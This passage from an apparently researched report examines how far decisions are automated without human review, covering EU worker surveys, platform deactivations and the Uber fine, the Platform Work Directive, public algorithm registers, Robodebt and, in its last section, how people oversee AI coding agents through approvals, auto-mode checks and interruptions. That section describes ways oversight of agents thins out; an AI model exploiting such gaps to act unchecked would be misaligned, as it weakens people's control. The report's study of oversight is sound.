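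The largest survey of workers is AIM-WORK, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It collected answers from 70,316 people in all 27 EU member states in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025) reports that more than 90% of EU workers use digital devices to do their job and about a third use AI at work. The JRC also found that digital monitoring is common, especially of working hours and of when people enter or leave, and that algorithmic management is less common. Monitoring includes keeping records that no one acts on, such as a log of workers' badge scans at a door.

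People who find and do work over the internet report the heaviest monitoring. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, a survey of these workers run with the European Labour Authority, three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens.

| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the result measures |
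| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2025 | managers in six countries | 40% to 90% of firms have at least one tool | use of a tool |
| EU-OSHA, 2024 | employers | 14.5% of firms use algorithmic management | use of a tool |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | workers | algorithmic management affects 42.3% | influence on work |
| JRC, 2024–2025 | workers in all EU states | over 90% use digital devices, and monitoring is common | use of tools and monitoring |
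| Eurofound and the European Labour Authority | online platform workers | three-quarters report constant time tracking | monitoring |

None of these results measures the absence of human review.

### Why managers and workers report different levels

Surveys of managers can show wider use of monitoring software than surveys of workers, because a manager answers for the whole firm and a worker only for herself. Suppose a company has 200 employees and uses software to track only its 30 delivery drivers. A survey of managers would count the company as a user, but only 15% of its workers could truthfully say that software monitors them.

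Some workers may not know whether software makes decisions about them. A shop assistant who gets her shifts from her supervisor cannot tell whether he planned them or copied them from a program. Workers can also wrongly blame software for a manager's decision. Managers know more about which software the firm has bought, but they may know less about how it affects workers.

These differences would lead managers to report more algorithmic management than workers do. Managers in the OECD's survey of Europe and the US did report more, but employers in EU-OSHA's survey reported much less. The results of the two employer surveys differ by a factor of more than five, while those of the two available worker surveys are fairly close, at 42.3% and 51.3% (the latter from a Eurobarometer poll). The wording of the question therefore seems to affect the results more than who answers it.

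The OECD attributes its high rates to its very broad definition, which includes software that only collects data about workers, so a firm with an electronic time clock counts as a user. Its rates are also shares of managers, which gives large firms more weight because they employ more managers, whereas a survey that weights every firm equally mostly describes small ones. This difference in weighting could reconcile EU-OSHA's result with the workers' answers. If the 14.5% of firms that use algorithmic management are mainly large, they could easily employ 42% of the workforce. US surveys of AI adoption show a similar gap between shares of firms and shares of jobs.

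### Why the surveys don't show a trend

No survey question about algorithmic management seems to have results from two waves with the same wording, so we cannot calculate a change or a halving time.

The closest we have to an earlier measurement is AMPWork, a survey the JRC ran before AIM-WORK, in Germany and Spain only. Between 10% and 20% of workers there were subject to digital monitoring and algorithmic management, according to the JRC's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*. Comparing this with Eurofound's 42.3% can't show a trend, because the two surveys come from different agencies, cover different countries and may define algorithmic management differently.

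A second wave of AIM-WORK could show whether software manages the tasks and shifts of more workers than before. Workers would be less able to report whether a person had checked a particular decision, because they rarely see that. A scheduling program's logs might record these checks, and an applicant tracking system's logs might do the same for rejections.

### When an app closes an account

Deactivation is the platforms' term for blocking a worker's account so that she can't receive jobs. It can last an hour or be permanent, and it is the decision on which workers, courts and regulators have gathered the most evidence.

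Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing, so roughly one respondent in seven had lost access to work over something they had not done. A person presumably reviewed many of these cases eventually, but only after the deactivation had taken effect.

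Simet and Bacciarelli work for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which ran the survey. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a human rights group, which would make the share too high. But drivers who have permanently lost their accounts may no longer be in the places or chat groups where researchers look for drivers, which would make it too low. The survey also relies on workers' beliefs about who deactivated them, and workers can't see whether an employee reviewed their case first.

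The fear of deactivation affects far more workers than deactivation itself. In Human Rights Watch's interviews in about a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A count of deactivations would not include this influence that software can have on drivers' choices.

Regulators can get closer to the facts because they can demand a company's internal evidence. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and when it suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked with the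 Dutch one. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them.

The case began with drivers asking for their own data. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French drivers find out how algorithms had made decisions about their work, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In 2020 the French Human Rights League complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. (Amsterdam courts have also ruled on requests by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola, in cases that turned partly on whether human reviews were real.)

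Data requests like these can show what happened to the people who make them. But the 170 drivers joined the complaint after something had gone wrong for them, so their cases can't be used to estimate the share of Uber's deactivations that software made alone.

Uber rejects the decision and plans to appeal. It says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, a person reviewed these cases before any permanent deactivation, and it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The authority disputes the last claim for drivers with low ratings. The two sides disagree less about the fraud cases, where Uber's defence concerns how long the suspensions lasted and what happened afterwards. Even a brief suspension was fully automated if nobody looked at the case before the driver lost access.

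Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, and told Reuters that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would be about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the case covers 2018 to 2022 and includes the fraud suspensions, which could be far more numerous. Pandemic travel restrictions may also have made 2021 unusually quiet.

Uber's figure of 126 is a rare example of a company's own count of deactivations for a stated reason, place and year. To show what share was automated, Uber would also have to report how many of the 126 cases a person reviewed before the deactivation. To show a trend, it would have to report both numbers for other years. The findings end in 2022, so they don't show how Uber handles deactivations now.

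Some American cities and states have their own rules on deactivation, including Seattle, where they have applied since January 2025. Such rules could produce better figures than surveys, because a labour office can ask every platform in its area for the same records. No city or state seems to have published a count of automated deactivations yet.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates the algorithmic management of people who get work through digital platforms, including cleaning, care and translation as well as deliveries and taxi rides. About 43 million people in the EU do such work. Most of the rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive is best known for a different provision, which presumes that workers are employees if the platform directs and controls them.

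The strictest rule requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It covers temporary suspensions, so a platform could no longer let software block a driver on its own for an hour on suspicion of fraud and review the decision later.

Software may make other decisions without a person reviewing them first. If it refuses to pay a courier for a delivery, for example, the platform must give her written reasons and a person to contact. She can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks, but she will already have gone without the money.

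Summaries of the directive tend to blur the difference between a rule that a person must decide first and a right to a later human review, which is much weaker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* describes access to human review of significant decisions, and *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of the German debate, refers to decisions that humans take or review. Both descriptions are correct for the directive as a whole.

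The third requirement is general oversight. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by software affect individual workers. It must have enough staff to do this, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The platform may not punish them for doing so. But like Arizona's rule on insurance denials, the directive sets no minimum time per case, so one employee could approve a list of 200 suspensions in ten minutes.

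None of this depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, so the European Commission's proposal to loosen that article would leave the rule on suspensions in place. Warehouse and office workers at companies that aren't platforms don't get the same protection. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for an initiative on algorithmic management that could cover them.

### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444, 2026), a Hungarian report based on a survey of the member states by the news site EUobserver. EUobserver's own article, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), gives the same number. Lithuania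 seems to have acted in the last few days before the deadline, because Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only the other three in late November.

Of the other 23 states, Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met some of the requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by late November, and France's labour minister had admitted that his country would be late.

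The European Commission can now start infringement proceedings, which can end in fines. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive, as it did in 2026 with its sustainability rules for companies. Associations of employers are already pressing for changes to the text.

The directive will require platforms to give national authorities information including how many people work through them, under what kind of contract, for how many hours and for what income. Deactivations could then be compared with the total number of workers, which is missing today. But the directive doesn't require platforms to report how many deactivations they make, or how long a person spent on each case. Platforms may choose to include these figures in their two-yearly evaluations, which authorities and workers can request.

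Suspended platform workers also receive written reasons, but there is no public database of these reasons like the one for content moderation. A researcher would have to collect them from workers one by one, and the sample would have the same bias toward people who complain.

National laws can require more than the directive does. Poland's draft law, published in August 2026, has detailed reporting obligations that go well beyond the minimum, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Czechia plans to make platforms register with its labour inspectorate and expects the main provisions to apply from 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). The register wouldn't count decisions, but inspectors could use it to identify which platforms to ask.

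An inspector who wants to measure automation should ask platforms how many suspensions the software proposed, how many of those an employee rejected, and how much time passed between the proposal and the decision. Asking only whether a person made each suspension decision is less useful. Where the directive is in force, the lawful answer is always yes, so the recorded automated share of suspensions should be zero from the first year.

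## What do public algorithm registers show about automated government decisions?

An **algorithm register** is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which launched two of the first registers in 2020, and cites a later count of 69 active registers worldwide. Several national registers are growing quickly, but this does not by itself show that governments are automating more decisions, because registers count systems. One system may decide ten cases a year or ten million, with or without a person involved. Of the registers described here, only the 2024 US inventory comes close to giving an automated share, and the government dropped the relevant question a year later.

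### One entry, field by field

The Dutch health inspectorate uses a system called NiZo to help choose which new care providers to look at first. Each new provider fills in a registration form, and a decision tree (a fixed sequence of rules) helps rank the providers by priority. The table summarizes the inspectorate's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, with the field on human involvement in bold.

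| Field | NiZo |
| --- | --- |
| Organization | health inspectorate |
| Description | rules that help prioritize new care providers |
| Publication category | impactful algorithm |
| Impact assessment | data protection impact assessment |
| Status | in use |
| Last change | 16 April 2026 |
| **Human intervention** | free text in the full entry |

Search results in the Dutch register show each system's category, impact assessment and status, but not the text on human intervention. To count the systems that make decisions without human intervention, someone would have to open more than 1,400 entries and interpret what each organization wrote.

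NiZo's description suggests that the software makes a recommendation and the inspectorate acts on it. But an inspector may never examine the providers at the bottom of the list, just as a recruiter may never open the applications that software ranks last. The fields above don't show how many providers NiZo ranks or how many of them an inspector then examines.

### What the registers ask about people

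| Register | Who reports | Entries | Human involvement | Share of entries without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | public bodies that have joined | 675 (January 2025), 1,034 (July 2025), 1,450 (June 2026) | free text | no count |
| UK | central government | about 6 (May 2024), 59 (May 2025), 125 (2026) | free text | no count |
| Canada, AI Register | federal institutions | 409 (November 2025) | no field | impossible to count |
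| US | federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | 710 (2023), 2,133 (2024), 3,611 (2025) | one question, in 2024 only | under 40% of the riskier uses |

Dutch ministries promised to register at least all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to parliament. In June 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 41 high-risk systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others. These categories describe how much a system matters and don't indicate whether a person reviews its decisions, since someone may check every case handled by a high-risk system and none handled by a trivial one.

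The UK's register uses a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The template includes questions about how often and on what scale an organization uses the tool, and what part people play in decisions and reviews. These are the right questions, but organizations answer them in their own words, so the answers can't be added up.

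The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns each system to one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Published assessments therefore show whether a person is required to make the final decision, but for systems at the lower levels they don't show whether a person makes it anyway.

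The second Canadian source is the AI Register, which the government launched in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. The register has fields for each system's users, status, capabilities, data sources and supplier, among others, but none for human involvement. For example, the border agency's entry for low-value courier shipments describes "probabilistic models for the risk scoring of packages", but does not give the share of packages that an officer looks at after the software has scored them.

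The most direct question came from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), it asked agencies whether the AI could "carry out a decision or action without direct human involvement" that could significantly affect rights or safety. More than 60% of the answers were "no", according to Das and colleagues.

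OMB asked agencies this question only about AI uses that the agencies themselves had classified as affecting rights or safety. These made up roughly 16% of the 2024 entries, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, or about 340 systems. If the 60% refers to those systems, at most about 135 could act alone, including any for which the agency left the answer blank.

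The question's wording makes even this figure hard to use. "No" could mean that a person is always involved, or that the software acts alone but without a significant effect. "Yes" means only that the software can act alone, so it would also apply to a system that does so once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) left the question out, so there is no second figure to compare with the first. The 2025 form still includes questions about appeals, fail-safes and operators' training, but only for high-impact systems in full use.

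Researchers at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez compile Chile's algorithm repository, largely from what they can find out about public bodies, so the number of entries partly reflects how hard they search.

### Why longer lists don't mean more automation

The US inventory grew by 69% between 2024 and 2025. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounted for 28% of the increase. NASA had started to include research projects that it hadn't previously reported, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's use of AI. Without NASA, the inventory grew by 51%.

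Even the 2024 count is uncertain. Government Executive (2026) reported growth of 105% from 2024 to 2025, based on an early 2024 count of 1,757 entries. Late reports from agencies raised that count to 2,133, which reduces the growth rate to about 69%.

Another rule change had the opposite effect. In 2025, OMB let agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as summarizing long reports or drafting documents, in a separate collective list. Uses that might have had their own entries in 2024 could therefore disappear from the main inventory even as more employees used them.

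In the UK, the number of published records has grown mostly because departments now have to publish them. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, after the standard became mandatory for central government. That implies about six records a year earlier, but the roughly tenfold increase does not show that departments' use of algorithms grew at the same rate.

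The government then promised to publish a record for every relevant tool its departments had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it did so by the end of that year, and gives a total of 125 records. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent compilation, has 136 records from 73 public bodies. If the departments have now caught up, growth in the number of records should slow sharply, but that won't mean they have stopped automating.

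Late registration also explains much of the Dutch growth. According to another Dutch government letter, the tax administration had identified 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39 of them, combining some to leave 35 published entries. The remaining algorithms will look like growth when they appear, even if the tax administration has used them for years. The benefits agency, whose false fraud accusations against parents brought down the Dutch government in 2021, was due to register its algorithms only in 2026.

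The number of organizations in the Dutch register rose from 471 to 513 between July 2025 and June 2026, and the average number of entries per organization from 2.2 to 2.8. Under Kitagawa's formula, the larger number of organizations accounts for about 105 of the 416 additional entries and the higher average for about 311. The higher average could come from new systems or from organizations registering a backlog of existing ones, and the monthly totals aren't enough to separate the two.

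Registers also include retired systems and systems not yet in use. About 9% of the US entries in 2025 described retired systems, and most of the inventory was still in development or on trial. In 2024 OMB required agencies to keep retired systems on the list, but in 2025 it let agencies remove them after one year. In Canada, 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production. A government could therefore double its number of entries before any of the new systems made a decision.

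Entries vary even more in the scale of the systems they cover than in their status. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studies a tool that caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use to determine who is eligible for welfare. The US Social Security Administration has a model that identifies disability claims with a high chance of approval, so that staff can settle them quickly. Each tool would normally get one entry, though the first serves a municipality and the second a country. More than three-quarters of the large US agencies have given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop. In the collective list, such a chatbot may appear only as a "yes" beside a task.

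### Missing systems and disappearing answers

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked 20 agencies' AI inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Five agencies gave comprehensive information about every use of AI they reported, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. Two agencies listed software that they later decided wasn't AI.

Some systems are missing because the rules exclude them. The US inventory leaves out defence and intelligence agencies. OMB's 2024 definition of AI also excluded software that only follows human-written rules, which many governments use to automate taxes, fines and benefits. These exclusions make the US inventory a poor guide to automated decisions, even though it is the longest list in the table. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organizations withhold information that could, for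 example, harm law enforcement or help people cheat a process. Information about fraud detection is an obvious candidate for withholding, although wrong decisions in that area can do serious harm.

Other systems are missing because the organization using them hasn't joined a register or hasn't listed them yet. Only 42 of more than 200 Canadian federal bodies appear in the AI Register. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam lists 69 algorithms, while Maastricht and Zwolle have joined but list none. Only two of the 25 regional health services have published anything. These differences probably don't mainly reflect how much software each organization uses. *Dutch Comfort* (2021), a critique of Amsterdam's register, argued that such lists are not a comprehensive answer to public accountability and ignore the political and economic incentives to automate.

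Answers in an existing entry can also disappear. Das and colleagues tried to follow systems in the US inventory from year to year. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so they matched entries by title and description. They linked 1,332 systems between the two years, out of 2,133 entries in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The unmatched entries may be new or discontinued, or agencies may have renamed, merged or split them.

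Among the linked systems, the answers depended heavily on the reporting agency. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' diagnoses, medications and race or ethnicity, but in 2025 it left those fields blank. The Justice Department filled in answers for many systems that it had previously left out. A comparison of the two years would therefore mostly reflect changes in how these two departments complete the forms.

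Agencies also decide which systems count as risky and therefore need a fuller account. Of the 272 linked systems that affected rights or safety in 2024, 44 were not classified as "high-impact" in 2025. Agencies moved 28 of these directly to "not high-impact", 18 of them without explanation.

The usual test is whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. This doesn't reliably show whether a human reviews the decision, because an agency can answer no whenever an employee signs off on the result. In 2025 the Justice Department twice listed PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. One of its offices classified the tool as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

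### Governments that counted decisions

In 2020 the Swedish National Audit Office examined automation by type of decision instead of by system, looking at how three agencies automated parental benefits, private individuals' annual income tax, and learner's permits for drivers. It found that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they didn't control or follow up the automated decisions well enough. It was particularly concerned about cases with a high risk of error or fraud.

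A Swedish agency can tell from its case files which decisions were automated, because each file should show whether an officer handled the case. It also has less reason than a British or American agency to name an officer who did nothing, because Swedish law has expressly allowed automated decisions since 2018. In Finland, a 2023 law lets agencies automate decisions that follow fixed rules, but they must first adopt and publish a formal decision to do so. These published decisions could form a better register than most because they concern procedures for deciding cases, though they would still need to include how many cases were decided to show a trend.

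The best trend data come from New South Wales, Australia. When someone doesn't pay a fine, the state's revenue office can send their bank a garnishee order, which requires the bank to hand over money from their account. The office issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to *The new machinery of government*, a 2021 report by the state's Ombudsman. On average, the number doubled about once a year. By 2016, software was choosing the debtors and issuing the orders without a person reviewing the individual cases.

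People had complained that the orders emptied their accounts, including accounts that held only welfare payments. In 2019 the revenue office began having an employee authorize the orders from a daily summary. With 1.6 million orders a year and about 250 working days, that is about 6,400 orders a day. A register with the question "Does a person authorize the decision?" would have recorded a change from full automation to none. In this report's terms, the employee's approval was nominal review, and the automated share may have stayed at practically 100%.

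The Ombudsman later surveyed the state's departments, agencies and councils, and published the results in 2024. The bodies that answered reported 275 automated systems in use or planned. Like a register, the survey counts systems rather than decisions, so the garnishee system would count as one however many orders it issued.

### Robodebt

Australia's federal government ran a much more notorious scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had earned more than they reported. The welfare agency had compared benefit and tax records for years, but its officers had to investigate any mismatch, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. From 2016, the agency shifted that work to the people concerned. If someone didn't supply evidence of their earnings, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

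Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no income for those six months. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. It therefore looks as if she failed to report A$13,000 and has to pay back much of her benefit.

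Interventions rose from roughly 20,000 a year to 20,000 letters a week. The government defended the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It then stopped relying on averaged income alone, and in May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

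Robodebt shows that a government can reverse even very large-scale automation. The reversal followed more than three years of complaints, press reports, critical reviews and lawsuits. Most people couldn't get a useful human review before the agency demanded money. As with Meta's cutback in automatic removals, fewer automated decisions don't imply more human review.

A register entry for Robodebt probably wouldn't have revealed what was happening. Under the US rules of 2024, the system wouldn't have needed an entry, because dividing by 26 is a rule written by people. Under broader rules, the agency could have truthfully written that it compares tax and benefit records to identify overpayments, that people can correct their details online, and that staff are available to help. The same entry could have appeared before 2016, since the agency was already comparing records, and its status would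 have been "in use" both before and after. The number of cases changed, and so did what an officer did before the agency raised a debt.

### Two fields that would make a series

Each entry in a register should therefore state how many decisions the system was used for in the past year, and what share of them a person reviewed before they took effect. If nᵢ is the first number for system i and rᵢ is the second, the automated share across the register is

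A = Σ nᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

The table shows an invented register with three systems.

| System | Decisions a year | Reviewed first, year 1 | Reviewed first, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit renewals | 2,000,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Parking permits | 50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Disability assessments | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |

A conventional register would list three systems in both years, all of them "in use". With the two extra fields, readers could calculate that the automated share rises from 89.4% to 94.2% and the human share falls from 10.6% to 5.8%, a halving time of about 14 months. They could also see that the entire change comes from benefit renewals and that people still review every disability assessment, which they could not learn from a single total.

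"Reviewed" needs a strict definition. Without one, the New South Wales revenue office could report that 100% of its decisions were reviewed, based only on a daily summary. An agency could report how many times an employee opened the individual file before the decision, and how many times they changed the proposed outcome. These numbers wouldn't establish that the reviews were careful, but they are harder to inflate than a yes-or-no answer.

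When several programs contribute to one decision, agencies should report it under only one of them. Each system needs a permanent ID number, and the government needs to keep each year's answers instead of replacing them. OMB's 2025 rules already use such numbers, but agencies may delete them from the public version, and 704 of that year's entries had no number.

Adding the two fields should not take much work where an agency already logs its cases. The UK's template comes closest to having them, because it already has questions about scale and human review. The government would mainly need to replace the free-text answers with two numbers and collect them every year.

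## What do surveys across sectors and usage records of AI agents add?

The systems described so far each make one kind of decision, such as whether to pay a claim. A language model, which produces text from written instructions, can help with almost any office task, so employees can stop checking work that their organization never decided to automate. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents said their organizations check everything that generative AI produces before using it, and about as many said they check a fifth of it or less. McKinsey published no comparable figure in 2026. Usage records from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, show that experienced users approve fewer of Claude's steps, but not whether they check the finished work instead.

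### One approval for 200 letters

Suppose an insurance employee reads each denied claim and writes a letter explaining the decision. She starts using a chatbot to draft the letters. At first she compares every draft with the file, but after a month without errors she only skims them. The insurer's records still show that she wrote every letter, and no survey of automated systems would detect the change.

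Then she gets an **agent**, a language model that uses tools to carry out many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending emails. She tells it to settle the 200 oldest claims under $300, then reads and approves its plan. The agent takes perhaps 2,000 actions, including 200 decisions. If nobody opens the individual claims before the agent decides them, all 200 decisions are fully automated, even though an approval log would show that a person approved everything the agent asked about.

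### How much AI output do employees check?

In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said that "employees review all content created by gen AI before it is used". McKinsey's examples of such content are a chatbot's reply to a customer and an image for an advertisement. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees review everything. The online survey covered 1,491 people in 101 countries in the second half of July 2024, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's contribution to the world economy.

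These answers put the average share of AI output that organizations check between 36% and 78%, if 27% of organizations check everything, another 27% check 20% or less, and the remaining 46% fall in between. This average doesn't account for how much AI output each organization produces, so most AI output could go unchecked even if the average were 78%.

The respondents may also know their organization's policy better than its practice. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 72% of the respondents who used AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. They are less likely than the employee who skims the letters to know how carefully she reads them.

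*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the later survey, of 1,719 people in May and June. Its question about checking was different: whether the organization has "determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". A company could truthfully answer yes after deciding that none of them do, so the survey doesn't update the 27% from the 2024 question. McKinsey could produce a good series by repeating that question, since 552 people answered both its 2025 and 2026 surveys. The amount of output to check is probably growing, because the share of respondents at large companies who reported scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

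McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and both reports link higher profits to practices that its consultants help companies introduce. It isn't obvious whether this commercial interest would raise or lower the amount of checking reported.

Other surveys tend to measure something other than how often people review AI decisions. The Bank of England and FCA ask how autonomous firms' AI uses are, and surveys of algorithmic management cover whether software affects workers. HR Dive reports that in a 2026 poll by the company Connext Global, 28% of American adults said workplace AI needs attention almost every time, and only 17% considered it reliable without human oversight. The poll measured opinions about how much checking AI needs, not how much checking people do.

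### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, unless the user switched these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

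These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't measure change over time. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results in February must have averaged at least about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Because new users delegate less, this growth could lower the overall rate of delegation even if each user was delegating more.

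Anthropic's employees intervened 5.4 times per Claude session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic suspects that many people approve out of habit, but someone who read every request carefully would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier approval rate of 93%, but that figure may have covered other users or other kinds of request, so the two don't establish a trend.

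Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of the separate steps. Some of them presumably want a different design, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to its separate steps.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A program now checks each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. The share of steps that people approve has presumably dropped sharply, but much of that drop would come from a setting that Anthropic chose.

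Anthropic, which benefits when customers let Claude run for longer, published the 97% figure to justify this change. Willison, a programmer who comments independently on AI tools, also thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

### Approving steps or checking results

Suppose three programmers each ask an agent to fix a fault in a payroll program, and each fix takes 60 actions. The first programmer approves every action, then installs the new version without looking at it. The second lets the agent run without approving each action, then reads and tests the changes before installing them. The third also lets the agent run, but installs the result unread. In a log of approvals, the first programmer looks the most careful, and the second and third look the same.

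If people approve fewer steps, they may be reviewing less overall, or they may be reviewing the results instead. The table shows which measurements could distinguish between these two explanations, assuming that the agent and its tasks stay the same.

| Measurement | If people review less | If people check results instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps approved by a person | falls | falls |
| Time spent reading finished work | doesn't rise | rises |
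| Deliberately planted errors caught before use | falls | stays about the same |
| Errors found later in a random sample | rises | stays about the same |

It is also tempting to count how often people correct the result, but that number falls when the agent gets better.

The higher rate of interruptions is only partly convincing as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, which is how Anthropic interprets it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. They also have more need to interrupt, because users who approve each step can refuse one instead.

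Checking the result works only if the agent hasn't already done something irreversible. Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that businesses and developers had built on Claude, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are probably concentrated in certain tasks, so checking only at the end is safer than this for most tasks and much riskier for a few.

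About 73% of the actions in that sample seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and the share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. For example, a record may contain a message from a person only because the agent is moderating that message. Someone may also check the outcome later in the customer's software, where Anthropic can't see it.

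People can move to checking results only as far as their time allows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees direct were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week, or the whole week if that output doubled.

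Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This is some evidence that people at Anthropic moved their oversight elsewhere, although few companies use agents as heavily. The same study found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. This doesn't show that people review the work carefully, because an agent that finishes at six in the evening may wait until its user returns in the morning.

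Anthropic also reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Claude did this work "under supervision", a phrase that could describe either the second or the third programmer.

### Delegation and collaboration in the Economic Index

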